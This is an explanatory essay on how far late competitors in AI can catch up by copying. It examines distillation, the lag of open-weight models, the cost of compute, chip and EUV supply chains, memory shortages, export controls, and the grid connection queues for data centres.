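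*Is data nonrivalrous*, a reply from the CGO, an American research centre, objects that these conclusions depend on how the two economists define data and rivalry. The definitions matter for AI because records are non-rival once they exist, but the people who produce them have limited time. A programmer who spends the morning correcting one company's model creates a useful record for that company but none for its competitors.

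*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers may train their models directly on feedback from users. Lambert thinks this could become the first technical area in which they clearly pull ahead. If it works well, the company with the most users will have a growing stock of data that nobody else can download. To get similar data, a late owner would need its own customers, who are much harder to acquire than a copy of a file.

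### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. It collects the model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar ones, a method called distillation. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design, but it gains some of the closed model's skills. This usually costs much less than developing those skills from scratch, although the developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on.

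Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but object when competitors distil those models. The leading developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, and in January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. These terms are hard to enforce because a question asked to train a model can look just like any other.

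It's hard to know how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in July 2026, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* gives much of the credit to Moonshot's skill in scaling up known methods, data and tools with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Distillation would also be a fragile way to catch up, because competitors need access to a model to collect its answers, and a leader could keep its best model private.

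### China's draft export controls

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has unusual influence over what late owners elsewhere can copy. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed in *Announcement No. 48* (2026) to control exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

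According to Rong, the core technology of other models would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all meet the parameter threshold.

The draft still allows most copying. It exempts technology already made public through open release or academic papers. This includes the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not released. For new open releases, China's commerce ministry (2026) promises automatic licences, which developers would receive more or less on application. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The controls would apply when a company installs a restricted, unpublished model on servers abroad, with easier terms if it uses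 its own cloud. They would also apply when a company sells or licenses the underlying technology to foreigners.

A government that issues licences automatically can later become slower to issue them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with the companies that make the most advanced Chinese models about restricting foreign access to them. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks about limiting transfers of key training data as well. Tighter rules would affect only future models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

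### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available measure of how long a late owner has to wait for a copy it can run itself. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as each major open model on a broad index to when the open model's weights became public. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

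In October 2025, Epoch AI used its own index of many benchmarks to put the average lag at about three months. It found an average of four months for January to May 2026. The difference in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled people.

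Narrower tests tend to show a longer lag for open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that developers can't see in advance.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
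|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

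The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that general indexes overstate the abilities of open models. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert also considers closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. An owner who wants to use a copied model for unfamiliar work should probably expect a delay closer to eight months than to three.

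All these figures also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a comparison of release dates would miss about seven months of its lead. Outsiders can't measure this part of the lag for current models, and it could grow if a leading developer found it more profitable to use its best model than to sell it.

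### How quickly the cost of a capability falls

An owner who starts late with little money can wait for the price of running a model to fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI found that the price for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on a harder one.

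Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), is that costs fall about 13-fold a year. Some capabilities have become cheaper much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Suppose an owner has a tenth of the leader's budget and wants to buy as many answers, of the same quality, as the leader buys today. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it has to wait about 11 months. The wait is about nine months if they fall 24.5-fold a year, and almost two years if they fall 3.23-fold.

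Waiting also helps owners who want to run a model on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Falling prices let a late owner do what the leader did last year, which is enough to run a good business but may not be enough to win a race for sites.

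### Methods that work better at large scale

Even a method that everyone knows may be worth more to an owner with more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient, and adding others from the literature still left the total below 100 times.

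To find out whether scale explained the difference, they trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

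The researchers then extended these trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large budget for 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient.
- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data added a factor of 3.7.
- The improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of 2.6.

Together these give a roughly 3,360-fold gain. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be about 20-fold. The same published knowledge therefore multiplied the large developer's compute 168 times as much as the small developer's.

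Few serious competitors are a million times smaller than the leader. If the gain rises smoothly between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.3 times larger. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would then be at a 23-fold disadvantage, measured by the compute each would have needed to get the same results with the old methods. As with an exponent above 1 in Tullock's contest formula, the smaller side loses ground even if it copies everything.

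The large figures are extrapolations from very small models, and they depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. They also end in 2023, before reasoning models. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It sorts well-known advances by whether they depend on large amounts of compute, and finds that the most important ones usually do. In a small test model, these compute-dependent advances had no effect or did slight harm, while the others helped at every scale.

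A small developer could therefore test an excellent idea and discard it as useless. It would have to learn the idea's value from a developer that had tried it at full scale, and that developer might well keep the result secret.

### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, who also worked on the scaling experiments, argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that returns to compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' compute grows exponentially faster.

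A simple version of the argument uses a standard scaling law, in which a model's error at predicting text is

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, A and α are constants, and L₀ is error that no amount of compute can remove. The rest is avoidable error. A richer developer can at best eliminate all of its avoidable error, so its advantage can't exceed the poorer developer's avoidable error. This limit shrinks as cheaper chips and better methods give the poorer developer more effective compute.

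If α is 0.1, close to the value in the scaling experiments, and the poorer developer's avoidable error is 1, a competitor with 100 times as much compute has an avoidable error of 0.63, a gap of 0.37. If some years later the poorer developer has 1,000 times its original compute, and the richer one has 10,000 times as much as the poorer, their avoidable errors are 0.50 and 0.20. The gap has narrowed to 0.30, although the richer developer's relative lead in compute is 100 times larger.

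Whether this counts as catching up depends on how error translates into useful work. The gap has narrowed, but the ratio of the poorer developer's avoidable error to the richer one's has risen from 1.6 to 2.5. Ratios can matter a lot in long tasks. An AI that goes wrong in 1% of steps completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, and one that goes wrong in 0.5% of steps does so 61% of the time. Gundlach and the other two researchers defend prediction error as a reasonable guide to important capabilities, citing benchmark evidence, but their argument is about a fixed kind of text prediction.

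Some recent models trained with relatively little compute have performed fairly well. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Lambert was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research.

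Chips are also needed after training, to run the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument about small budgets to the compute that a model uses while it answers. Using more compute on a single task also brings diminishing returns, and they diminish sharply on METR's measure of task length. But the paper also considers an owner who spends a growing budget on more tasks, with the same compute for each, and this spending needn't bring the same diminishing returns. An owner with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an AI engineer, and a late owner with an identical model can't match that by downloading anything.

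### What the delay costs a late owner

A late owner can use published ideas almost at once. By general measures, it can download a model about as good as the best public one three or four months after that model's release. The lag is six to ten months for cybersecurity and for tests that developers can't prepare for. Secret methods spread more slowly, through staff, distillation and rediscovery, and records of users' work may not spread at all. This suggests that a copier may stay a few months behind indefinitely, but not that a leader can keep a particular capability to itself for long.

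The race for sites shows roughly how much those months matter. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months, the leader's AI can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If owners have equal numbers of chips and claim sites in proportion to this length, the late owner gets 36% of the sites still unclaimed, instead of half. With a lag of nine months, it gets 24%.

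Task length is a rough measure of how fast an owner can acquire things, and a late owner that rents the leader's public model might have no lag. Chips could matter more than either of these points. If a leader that is 4.4 months ahead also has twice as many chips, the late owner's share falls from 36% to 22%, assuming claims rise in proportion to both task length and chips.

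## Chip factories and their output

Anyone who downloads a competitor's model still needs chips to run it, and very few companies can make them. A chip factory, or fab, combines copyable knowledge with rival goods. The design of a chip is a file, and the recipe for making it is knowledge that many fabs could use at once. The machines and wafers are rival goods. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a fab prints many chips together, so a wafer covered in one customer's processors has no room for another's.

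More fabs can be built, unlike the 100 sites in the race. An owner who starts late can pay for new capacity, so the value of a head start depends on how long adding capacity takes and who can afford it.

### From lithography machine to accelerator

Making an AI accelerator, the processor that trains and runs large models, starts with lithography. A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. A chip factory repeats lithography and hundreds of other steps to build the processor layer by layer. Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor quickly. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory on a single base.

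| Step | Main suppliers | Cost of adding capacity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | Over $200 million a machine | Output growing about 30% a year |
| Advanced processor fabs | TSMC (about 70% of contract chipmaking), Samsung, Intel | $20 billion or more a fab | 2–4 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (about 60%), Micron, Samsung | About $15 billion a fab | 2–4 years |
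| Advanced packaging | TSMC (most of it) | A few billion dollars a plant | 1–3 years |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (well over half), Google, Amazon, AMD | Hundreds of millions of dollars a design | 2–3 years |

The market shares are estimates for 2025, and the costs and times are rough figures based on recent projects. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. As of 2024, it expected to spend $65 billion on that fab and two more.

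Buyers have the most choice among accelerator designs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that took years to build. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one designer. But TSMC makes the main processors for all four, using machines from ASML, so a shortage at either company affects every designer.

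ASML can't expand quickly. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 a year. By October it was warning that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Shilov (2026) reports that customers are eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030 in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

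### Why a machine and a recipe are not enough

A chip factory with the right machines can still produce mostly scrap. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 steps and a single failure ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work, but at 99.9% only about 37% do. The fraction that works is called the yield, and engineers raise it through long experience with their own machines. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can use it but haven't written it down and perhaps couldn't.

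Intel ran into this problem when it moved production between its own fabs. A new fab would often start with lower yields than the original and take a long time to catch up, even though it had the recipe. From the late 1980s onwards, Intel developed a method called Copy Exactly to solve this. Engineers at the new site had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, even the purity of chemicals and the length of pipes. They then compared the two fabs' measurements at each step, and finally their yields. If a result differed, they were supposed to find the cause instead of adjusting a setting to compensate.

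The method worked well, so copying a fab is possible. But the copiers had the original fab's full cooperation and could measure anything they liked. A competitor who obtained the recipe by theft or by hiring a few engineers would have to guess which details mattered.

New machines also take time to master. ASML delivered its first High NA machine, a more precise type of EUV system, to Intel in December 2023. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Intel was using High NA machines for some layers of processors that it shipped to customers, with yields that matched those from older EUV machines. This took two and a half years even with ASML's help, though part of the delay may reflect Intel's choice of when to use the machines in a product.

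An obedient AI could speed up this learning by analysing measurements that engineers overlook. But a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced fab, so a fab can complete only about four trials a year if each depends on the result of the last. An owner with many fabs can run more trials at once, so better AI may help the established chipmaker at least as much as the newcomer.

### China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

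The Chinese government has plenty of money and a strong motive to copy ASML, and Chinese fabs already use many of ASML's older machines. China's progress is therefore a good test of how fast a determined latecomer can catch up.

The latest public advance is in the light source of an EUV machine, where a powerful laser turns a small target into light-emitting plasma. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype that produces just over 15 watts and has run continuously for 100 hours. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). All else being equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer as one with a 250-watt source.

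Langdao Silex says that 90% of the components in the prototype EUV light source are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away and describes power and long-term stability as major challenges. A complete EUV machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a mechanism that positions wafers very precisely.

Experts in South Korea are more doubtful and question whether China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-backed projects to show results.

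Reuters gave a more optimistic picture in December 2025, reporting that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of a whole EUV machine. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and needed almost two decades to bring EUV into mass production. A team copying the machine should be faster because it knows the method works and can hire people who have used it, but a few chips from a prototype would still be far from a reliable supply.

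China has made more progress with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use in July 2026. Ahn is cautious here too, having yet to hear of mass production with a Chinese DUV machine announced a few years ago. DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips. In 2023, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used foreign DUV machines to make such a processor for a Huawei phone by exposing some layers several times, which costs more and usually lowers the yield.

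### Buying chips before anyone has made them

A buyer can take a rival good off the market before it exists by contracting for a factory's future output. In October 2025, Nvidia had about $50 billion of commitments to suppliers, and Morgan Stanley had estimated that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's supply of the most important type of advanced packaging in 2026. A new chip designer with an excellent product could still find that TSMC had no capacity for it.

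Memory makers have started to sell the same way. All of 2027's output of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, had sold out by August 2026, according to iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026). Samsung is moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multiyear agreements, Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung*. Some customers also have memory makers as investors. An announcement from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors in an Anthropic funding round.

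*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. An amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due within a year and about half by the end of 2030. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, so the first year's payments are slightly more than it would earn in a year at that rate.

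Of the $895.4 billion in these contracts, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total covers leases and infrastructure as well as chips.

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Forlini adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. To rely less on them, Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres that partners will build and manage.

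Advance purchase resembles a priority rule, because whoever signs first gets the output. But the first buyer has to pay, so the late owner keeps money it can invest elsewhere. The late owner loses time, plus any difference between the contract price and the price it pays later.

Buying chips early can also go badly. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own obligations to pay for compute remain. If demand for AI fell sharply, owners who had waited could rent the unwanted chips cheaply. An owner who expects such a fall has good reason to wait, but may have to go without chips for years if it doesn't come.

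### Who lost out in the memory shortage

People who buy cheap phones are the clearest losers so far. AI accelerators and phones compete for memory because the same companies make the memory for both, often in the same fabs. High-bandwidth memory also takes up roughly three times as much wafer space as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data.

The market researcher IDC reported in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, gives its forecasts:

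| | 2025 | 2027 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 953 million | −25% |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
| Average phone price | About $455 | $682 | +50% |

The 2025 price follows from IDC's forecast rises of 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if nobody changes a price. The increase therefore doesn't mean that every phone will cost 50% more. Shipments of phones above $200 would grow by about 40 million over the two years, though some of these are probably the same models as before at a higher price.

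Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger part of their cost. If memory adds $40 to the cost of each phone, covering it raises the price of a $150 model by 27% but that of a $1,000 model by only 4%. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments by 15.8%. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Apple and Samsung were the only companies to gain market share in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung has an advantage because it makes memory.

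The losses are heaviest in poorer regions. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments in 2026 would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa, 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, and only 6.3% in North America. The shortage then worsened. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments fell by 22% in the third quarter, the largest drop on record.

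Personal computers are following a similar path. IDC expects 227 million to ship in 2027, the fewest since 2005. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) describes affordable machines being pushed out of the market. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, because new memory capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

AI companies were willing to pay more, and auctions of scarce goods favour the bidder with more money, so nobody had to shut phone buyers out deliberately. Someone who wanted a $150 phone had very little influence to begin with. The shortage is therefore better evidence about how unequal wealth decides who gets a rival good than about whether an owner can keep its share by copying a competitor of the same size.

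### Export controls

A government can also prohibit sales to a buyer, whatever the buyer offers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, including many products that foreign companies make with American technology. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China, and has since restricted sales of some DUV machines.

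Controls like these work best where there are few suppliers. Wright (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, summarises a framework by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe in which a good is more strategic if newcomers face high barriers, or if a country depends on a few foreign suppliers and has no good substitutes. In 1941, for example, the United States supplied 80% of Japan's oil and then cut it off. Army rifles matter in a war but aren't strategic in this sense, since almost any country can make them. Wright describes the barriers to entering AI as low, which is still fairly accurate for published algorithms but not for EUV machines or advanced fabs.

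The controls make chips harder for Chinese companies to obtain. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But many chips get through. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful accelerator but not its newest, in return for 25% of the revenue.

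Equipment makers have also lost sales. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML expected its revenue from China to collapse in 2026, although it could still sell some older DUV models there. The law may explain only part of the fall, because Chinese chipmakers had bought unusually large numbers of machines in 2023 and 2024, partly in case the rules tightened.

It's harder to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best public closed models by only a few months on general indexes, so the controls haven't kept the knowledge out of China. They probably do more to limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company can run and how many experiments it can try. They also send Chinese chip and equipment makers customers who might otherwise have bought foreign products, which could help China copy the supply chain sooner.

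### How long it takes money to produce more chips

An optimist can reply that a late owner with enough money can buy chips or pay someone to build more. This is partly true even now for a very rich owner. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX, which also develops AI, already owned the Nvidia chips and was willing to rent them to a competitor even during a shortage.

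In the short run, though, such deals mostly move existing chips from one user to another. If every late owner offers more money, the price rises and the number of chips hardly changes. Producing many more chips takes at least two to four years, the time needed to build a fab, and possibly longer if the fab has to wait for ASML's machines.

A head start fades as output grows. Suppose the world makes 100 units of chips in the first year and 30% more each year after that. One owner buys all the output for the first two years. From the third year on, a latecomer with equal resources buys half.

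| End of year | Leader's chips | Late owner's chips | Late owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 315 | 85 | 21% |
| 4 | 424 | 194 | 31% |
| 5 | 567 | 337 | 37% |

By the end of year 10 the late owner has 47%. If chips last only five years, the late owner reaches 50% by the end of year 7, because by then the leader has retired every chip it bought before the late owner arrived. Owners of land or an orbit don't have to keep replacing what they own.

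The example assumes that the leader gains only chips from its two-year head start. At the recent rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double more than four times in those two years. If the leader earned much more money in that time, it could outbid the late owner in year 3, and the shares would not converge.

The wait is longest for owners that existing suppliers can't or won't serve. A company with good credit in a friendly country can sign a contract today for chips that arrive in a few years. A poorer company may have to rely on rented models, since suppliers are unlikely to sign with a buyer that might be unable to pay. China has to reproduce much of the supply chain itself, and estimates of when it will master EUV lithography alone range from 2028 to more than a decade from now.

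## Electricity, grid connections and data-centre sites

An owner with plenty of chips still needs buildings with enough electricity to run them. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company's biggest problem was now a lack of finished buildings close to power, rather than the supply of chips. Without such buildings, chips could sit in storage.

### What makes a site valuable

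A large AI data centre uses a great deal of electricity in one place. ERCOT (2026), which runs the grid for most of Texas, equates 75 megawatts with the demand of 18,750 homes during peak hours. At that rate, a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus uses as much power as 250,000 homes do during those hours.

The site also needs cooling, fibre-optic cables and permission to build. Developers can save water with sealed cooling systems that use more electricity, and they can usually lay fibre to a remote site faster than a utility can build a high-voltage line. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks developers now value fast, reliable access to power above everything else and are running out of sites that offer it.

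A wind farm or gas plant hundreds of miles away can generate a data centre's electricity, but the electricity has to reach the site through particular lines and a particular substation, whose transformers can carry only so much. If a substation has 500 megawatts to spare and one company takes 400, only 100 remain for everyone else. Connections are reproducible, since a utility can add transformers and lines, but the work often takes years. Until then, the spare capacity is fixed, like the number of sites in the 100-site race.

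### How a request moves through the queue

The details vary between grids, but most large connections go through four steps:

1. **Application.** A developer asks the utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. It pays a fee and may have to show that it controls the land.
2. **Study.** Engineers model the grid with the new demand added, usually on the assumption that every project ahead in the queue will go forward. They look for overloaded lines and check that a sudden loss of the data centre wouldn't destabilise the system.
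3. **Upgrade costs.** If the grid can't cope, the engineers list the lines and transformers it would need. The developer may pay for them, or the utility may spread the cost over all its customers.
4. **Agreement.** The developer signs a contract and posts financial security. The utility then builds the connection and switches it on.

The order of the queue can matter a lot at the third step. Suppose the first applicant asks for 400 of the substation's 500 spare megawatts, and the second asks for 300. The first may need only a short cable. The second is 200 megawatts short, so it might face a $200 million upgrade that takes five years, even if its project is better in every other way.

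If the first applicant drops out, the second may not need the upgrade, and the engineers have to start again. New applications caused the same problem at ERCOT, because each large project could invalidate the studies of projects further along. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* describes a system that was designed for 40 to 50 projects and received 225 new requests.

### First come, first served and first ready, first served

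Under first come, first served, the application date decides who gets the spare capacity. This priority rule rewards people for applying before they know whether they will build. Suppose an application costs $300,000, and a developer who finds a buyer can sell the site and its place in the queue for a profit of $30 million. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of finding a buyer is above 1%. Serious developers also apply at several sites, because they don't know which utility will offer power first.

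Power plants have gone through queues like this for much longer than data centres have. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 14% of the generating capacity that developers asked to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023.

Under first ready, first served, the operator studies projects in groups and advances those that meet requirements such as control of the land and a large deposit. If the applicant for 400 megawatts has no land, and later applicants for 300 and 200 megawatts do, the later two can have all 500 megawatts. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, adopted this approach for power plants. The federal regulator accepted the rules in November 2022, and PJM (2025) reports that PJM had cleared enough of its backlog by July 2023 to begin the change.

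A late owner benefits from being able to overtake an idle claimant. But the new rule doesn't end speculation, because a rich company can buy options on land and post deposits at 20 sites, then build at three. A smaller owner may be able to afford only one site. Under the rule, success depends less on filing early and more on resources, which can favour large owners if a group of sites is worth more together than separately.

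The size of the deposit matters too. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its basic study of a large load, and a further $200,000 deposit if a more complicated study is needed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites the commission's earlier finding that these deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may deter applicants with little money, but a one-gigawatt campus can cost around $50 billion with its chips, and its developer could apply at 20 sites for $6.2 million in fees and deposits.

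Larger commitments seem to work better. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

### The queue in Texas

The Texas queue held about 226 gigawatts in December 2025, according to *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025). By August 2026 it held as much as 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026).

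Most of these projects exist mainly on paper. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown from April 2026:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on | 3.2 | 1% |
| Already using power | 5.9 | 1% |

ERCOT responded by studying projects in batches instead of one at a time. The first batch, called Batch Zero, sorts projects into three classes. "Base load" projects keep the capacity they received in earlier studies. "Studied load" projects share what remains, and each may get all the capacity requested, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. "Excluded" projects have to wait.

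Within the second class, an application from January has no automatic advantage over one from June, but meeting the deadline does give an advantage. Developers had to submit their studies by 10 July 2026 to enter Batch Zero, and anyone who missed that date can't apply for the next batch until summer 2027. Even those who met it were not due to learn how much power they would get until spring 2027, and ERCOT planned to publish the final list of grid upgrades that autumn.

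Developers also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Enverus, an energy-data company. A one-gigawatt campus would have to post $50 million, only about 0.1% of the campus's cost including chips. Enverus expects 55 projects totalling 21.7 gigawatts to qualify for Batch Zero. State officials thought that up to 200 gigawatts might qualify, though they considered only 65 gigawatts most likely to be built by 2032. A developer can hardly know how many competitors it has when the estimates differ this much.

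On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped all new data-centre approvals on the ERCOT grid until an audit was complete. Developers must report who owns each project, how much water it will use, how they will cool it and what tax breaks it receives. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, describes most of this as work that ERCOT had already planned and has now moved to the start of the process. Weber (2026) reports in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* that the number of data centres ERCOT would survey later rose above 400, and in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish by December.

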